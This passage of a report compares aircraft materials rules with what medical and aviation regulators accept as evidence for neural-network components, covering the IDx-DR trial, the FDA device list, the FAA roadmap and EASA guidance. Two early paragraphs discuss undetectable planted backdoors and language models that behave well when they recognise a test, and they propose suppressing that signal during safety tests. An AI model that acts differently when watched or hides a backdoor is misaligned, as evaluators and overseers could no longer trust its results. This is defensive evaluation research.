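The team then built a monitor that checks whether enough of the relevant patterns are present. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, it ranked an image containing the runway above one without it 96 percent of the time. In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of a system's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. This is one of the few concrete proposals for monitoring the internal picture.

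The 82 percent is encouraging but weak evidence. The detector trained from scratch scored 80 percent, although its errors were much larger, so the measure does not distinguish a good network from a worse one. The team's calculation may also have raised the score, because it gives more weight to frequent patterns, which may have steadier rates. If all four sources share some accidental feature, such as clear skies, the method would label it as content. The team did not remove individual patterns to see whether the predictions changed, which would have been a stronger test. The monitor's task was also easy, because the images without a runway were images with the runway cropped out.

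Inspection of this kind is most useful where there are few test images. If it shows that a detector uses runway edges and ignores the simulator's colours, testers have more reason to expect the detector to work at an airport they did not visit. Inspection offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, because the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, for some networks, even full access to the weights is not enough to detect a planted backdoor.

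Testers could use a language model's internal signals to check more directly whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in experiments on 37 open models that researchers can strengthen or weaken the internal signals of evaluation awareness. A tester could weaken the signal and repeat a safety test. If the model then attacked more often, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the tester might have suppressed only part of the signal.

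## What regulators accept as evidence for learned components

A developer can sample a network's performance, search for failures and inspect its internal patterns, but a regulator has to decide how much of this evidence is enough. Medical regulators have approved learned components based on their results in a sample of patients, whereas aviation authorities mainly ask how the developer chose the data, trained the network and tested it.

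### An eye-screening trial with a fixed pass mark

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, authorised it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images, a first for any medical AI system. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design and statistics.

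The team enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary-care practices. Practice staff with four hours' training took the photographs and ran the system. Specialist readers judged each person's eyes from wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by experts. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to need a referral.

The trial measured the system's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears).

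| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance assumed in planning the trial | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| 97.5% lower confidence limit | 81.1% | 86.5% |

To succeed, IDx-DR had to beat both pass marks with 97.5 percent confidence. In the materials handbook's terms, the sensitivity test required a content of 75 percent, meaning that at least 75 percent of people with the disease would get the right answer. A B-basis calculation fixes the content at 90 percent and finds the corresponding strength, whereas the trial fixed what counts as a right answer and tested whether the content was high enough. In both cases, the sample result has to exceed the value that users may then assume. For example, IDx-DR would have needed to flag about 161 of the 198 patients, or 81 percent, to show that its true sensitivity was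 above 75 percent.

Abràmoff and colleagues also say that the system exceeded an endpoint of 85 percent, but only its observed sensitivity did. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85 percent, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in five. A clinic that wants a figure comparable to a design value should therefore use the lower limit of 81 percent.

The system missed one case in eight, which would make a component useless for landing an aircraft, but in eye screening the alternative was often worse. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The system also flagged 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were milder.

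### How well the trial sample represented patients

The trial met several of the conditions a materials engineer would set. An outside company locked the system before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the data were final, so nobody could adjust the network to the test. The FDA authorised the system for the population the team sampled, adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

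Partway through, however, the team began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases, so the sample was not purely random. Of the 198 cases, 101 came from this group. The analysis corrected specificity for the change but not sensitivity. If the extra cases were more advanced, they may have been easier to detect. Any effect on sensitivity is probably small, because the system still flagged 85 percent of the 160 people whose disease did not yet threaten their sight.

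Patients at one practice share staff and equipment, so their results may be correlated, like those of coupons from one batch. The team found no significant difference between sites, but with about 20 cases at each, this is weak evidence that the results are independent. Even if a correlation of 0.05 made the 198 cases equivalent to about 102 independent ones, the lower limit on sensitivity would still be about 79 percent.

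The system rejected the photographs of 33 people and so gave them no result. Ten of them had the disease. If a clinic failed to refer such people, the system's sensitivity in practice would be 83 percent. Rejecting an image is safe only if someone acts on the rejection, as when a runway monitor hands over to other guidance.

The trial also shows that laboratory results can mislead. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory data set, so the miss rate was about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to ordinary staff taking the photographs, less selective enrolment and a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, the human readers judged the same flat images as the system and could not see some of the swelling that three-dimensional photographs reveal.

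### More than 1,600 authorised devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the previous year's total at 1,451 and notes that none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model. A July 2026 study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found few devices in many other specialties that treat large numbers of patients. The FDA's experience is therefore mostly with narrow systems that read one kind of image.

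Unlike IDx-DR, most of these devices came through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route accounted for 96 percent of the list when it had 1,247 entries, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

The 510(k) route resembles the equivalence test that lets a new factory use existing design values, but its basis for comparison is weaker. The factory's material is compared with the original database, while a 510(k) applicant may compare its device with one that was itself cleared by comparison with a third, so small losses can build up over successive comparisons. Two networks that read the same kind of scan may also share no training data or weights.

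Critics also object that the public can see little of the evidence. IntuitionLabs cites gaps that researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum*. The FDA's list gives each device's name, maker, review panel and decision date, but no error rates, so a hospital cannot use it to compare two devices the way a designer uses a handbook to compare two laminates.

Good performance on old images also doesn't guarantee good performance at a new hospital. The breast-screening system described earlier recalled far more women at the London sites than expected from its results on past cases. A trial in working clinics, like the one for IDx-DR, is more likely to reveal such a problem before approval. Some companies still run these trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a later eye-screening system,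 with more than 1,200 patients in total.

### The FAA's plan for frozen networks

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing criteria, and it sets no content or confidence level. The agency expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for frozen networks. These rules require equipment to do its intended job and limit the harm from failures. Applicants lack an accepted way to show that a network complies, since nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

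The FAA intends to develop the criteria through individual projects, starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Experimental aircraft and small drones can provide early experience. For each project, the agency and the applicant record the evidence they will use in an issue paper, and the final criteria appear in special conditions that can guide later projects. Once several projects have produced stable criteria for one use, the FAA plans to publish them in a position paper and eventually in advisory circulars like the one for material design values.

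| Planned step | Date in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Draft policy asking applicants to disclose AI early | End of 2024 |
| Research on testing systems as black boxes | End of 2025 |
| Position papers on specific uses | Early 2026 |
| Research on numerical methods for analysing networks | Mid-2026 |
| Advisory circulars | None |
| Industry standard for frozen networks | None |
| Industry standard for validating black-box algorithms | None |

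The last item would be the closest to coupon testing, because it would justify trust in a network from its inputs and outputs alone. The FAA proposes it only for networks where such a strategy is "adequate" and leaves open which organisation would write it.

The agency thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen networks might be possible between 2027 and 2029. An applicant in 2026 therefore cannot expect a general rule for such networks and has to negotiate the evidence for each project.

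### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) is far more detailed. It sets objectives for applicants and describes methods that the agency expects to accept for meeting many of those objectives. It covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision, and excludes networks that keep learning in service. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance.

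The applicant must list the variables that define the operating domain, such as weather, altitude or image brightness, and their permitted ranges. The system must detect inputs outside those ranges and remain safe when they occur. EASA expects industry standards to specify how developers choose the variables.

The applicant must show that the data are complete and representative. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each, as Stefani and colleagues did for collision avoidance. To be representative, the data should be drawn independently from the right distribution. Standard statistical tests can check this for a variable such as altitude, but EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image.

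Stefani and colleagues read the guidance as requiring evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. No tolerance bound can provide this, since even an A-basis value allows 1 percent of the material to be weaker.

For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test set should share no data point with the training or validation sets. Taken literally, this would allow a developer to train on one video frame and test on the next frame from the same landing. Keeping all frames from a landing in the same set would give much better evidence of independence.

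**Generalisation.** The applicant has to provide a bound on the gap G between the error rate in training and the error rate in service, in the form

Pr(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here 1 − δ is the confidence, as in a tolerance bound, and ε is the largest gap allowed. EASA specifies neither. One formula it offers is

G < √{ [ d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n },

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how many inputs a family of networks can label in every possible way. For a family with d of one million, ten million training images would limit the gap only to about 55 percentage points. The agency concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and accepts bounds from a separate test set instead, the approach in its work with Daedalean.

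Where a numerical safety assessment is necessary, the test results should give a "conservative estimation" of the probability of each kind of failure. A basis value is conservative in this sense, but the word "conservative" does not specify a confidence level. After 1,000 independent approaches without a failure, an applicant could report an upper bound on the failure probability of 0.23 percent at 90 percent confidence or 0.46 percent at 99 percent, and both would be conservative. Under the concept paper, applicants should define the acceptable levels for model metrics such as stability and robustness themselves.

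EASA limits how much can depend on these estimates. At first it will not accept networks at the two highest design assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The next level down covers major failures, which aviation practice usually limits to about one per 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate under the zero-failure rule would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. EASA cites limited experience and a lack of accepted methods, but its limit also excludes the functions for which sampling is least practical.

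### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into formal requirements. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers assistance to people and human-AI teaming, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

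In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA 2026). It would extend the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Actual approvals will show more clearly what evidence is enough. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency was working on several certification projects and might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026.

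Both authorities expect a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to help. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and US standards organisations, released a draft for consultation in August 2025 and at that time aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EASA's (2026) overview of its AI work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, does not mention a finished standard. After publication, each authority would still have to accept the standard as a way of complying with its rules.

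The US and European approaches differ most in the order of work. EASA writes general objectives first and refines them through projects, so a developer can see early what the agency is likely to ask. The FAA runs projects first and generalises from them, which reduces the risk of writing a rule that no real network can meet but leaves other developers waiting. EASA also covers ethics, while the FAA leaves wider social questions outside its roadmap. Both agencies start with frozen networks and less critical functions, and both leave the numerical level of proof open. These shared positions matter most for the comparison with materials.

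### Why authorities prefer evidence about process

Aviation authorities already judge ordinary software by its development process. Judging neural networks the same way lets EASA keep its existing safety assessments largely unchanged, since the agency says that a conventional assessment assigns failure probabilities only to hardware.

DO-178, the airborne software standard, has exact requirements, but they concern the development process. *Bounding the Black Box* nonetheless presents it as proof that AI regulation could have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. The materials rule would have been a better example of a numerical threshold.

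EASA argues in its 2026 overview that a network's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. In its concept paper, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. The FAA thinks no single kind of evidence will suit every application, because the applications vary too much and its own experience is too limited.

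EASA distinguishes randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more data can reduce. The materials rule makes a similar distinction between content and confidence. It deals with missing knowledge by setting a confidence level of 95 percent, whereas EASA relies on its objectives for the learning process.

Process evidence is most useful where it supports a statistical claim. Records of how the developer collected and separated the data can show whether 10,000 test images were independent and whether anyone had used them to choose the network, which test results alone cannot show. Materials engineers rely on the same kind of evidence when they require an approved specification and a stable production process.

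Following a good process does not establish the failure rate, though. If one failure in 10,000 approaches is acceptable, an authority could ask for both a controlled process and an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated confidence. No test is large enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently rare, and process evidence cannot show this either, so it is better to keep the network out of roles where its failure would be catastrophic or give it an independent backup.

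### The materials rule beside the AI texts

The table compares each clause of the US materials rule, section 25.613, with its nearest counterpart for learned components.

| Clause | Nearest counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Approved specification and statistical basis | EASA's requirements for data, training and model description; IDx-DR's locked system and trial | No shared material specification: each developer writes its own |
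| (b) 99/95 for single members, 90/95 for redundant ones | EASA's "conservative estimation"; IDx-DR's pass marks at 97.5% confidence | No agreed content and confidence for each severity of failure |
| (c) Effects of the environment | EASA's operating domain, tests in adverse conditions and monitoring of inputs | No agreed method for choosing the variables |
| (d) Empty | None | None |
| (e) Premium selection | None needed for identical copies | None |
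| (f) Other values that the FAA approves | FAA issue papers and special conditions | No general criteria yet for approving other evidence |
| Handbooks that support the rule | The FDA's device list | No published database of characterised components, with their error rates |

Under clause (b), the required content depends on the consequence of a failure. For more serious failures, the aviation texts require more rigorous development or exclude the network altogether. An authority could add a required content and confidence for each level without removing any process requirements.

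The missing specification and the missing database are connected, because manufacturers need a common specification to share design values. An exact specification is easier to provide for a network than for a material, since the weights and the software that runs them define the component completely. A shared database would have to state the camera, the operating domain and the mix of conditions behind each error rate. A developer could then reuse a result at another airport only after showing that conditions there were similar.
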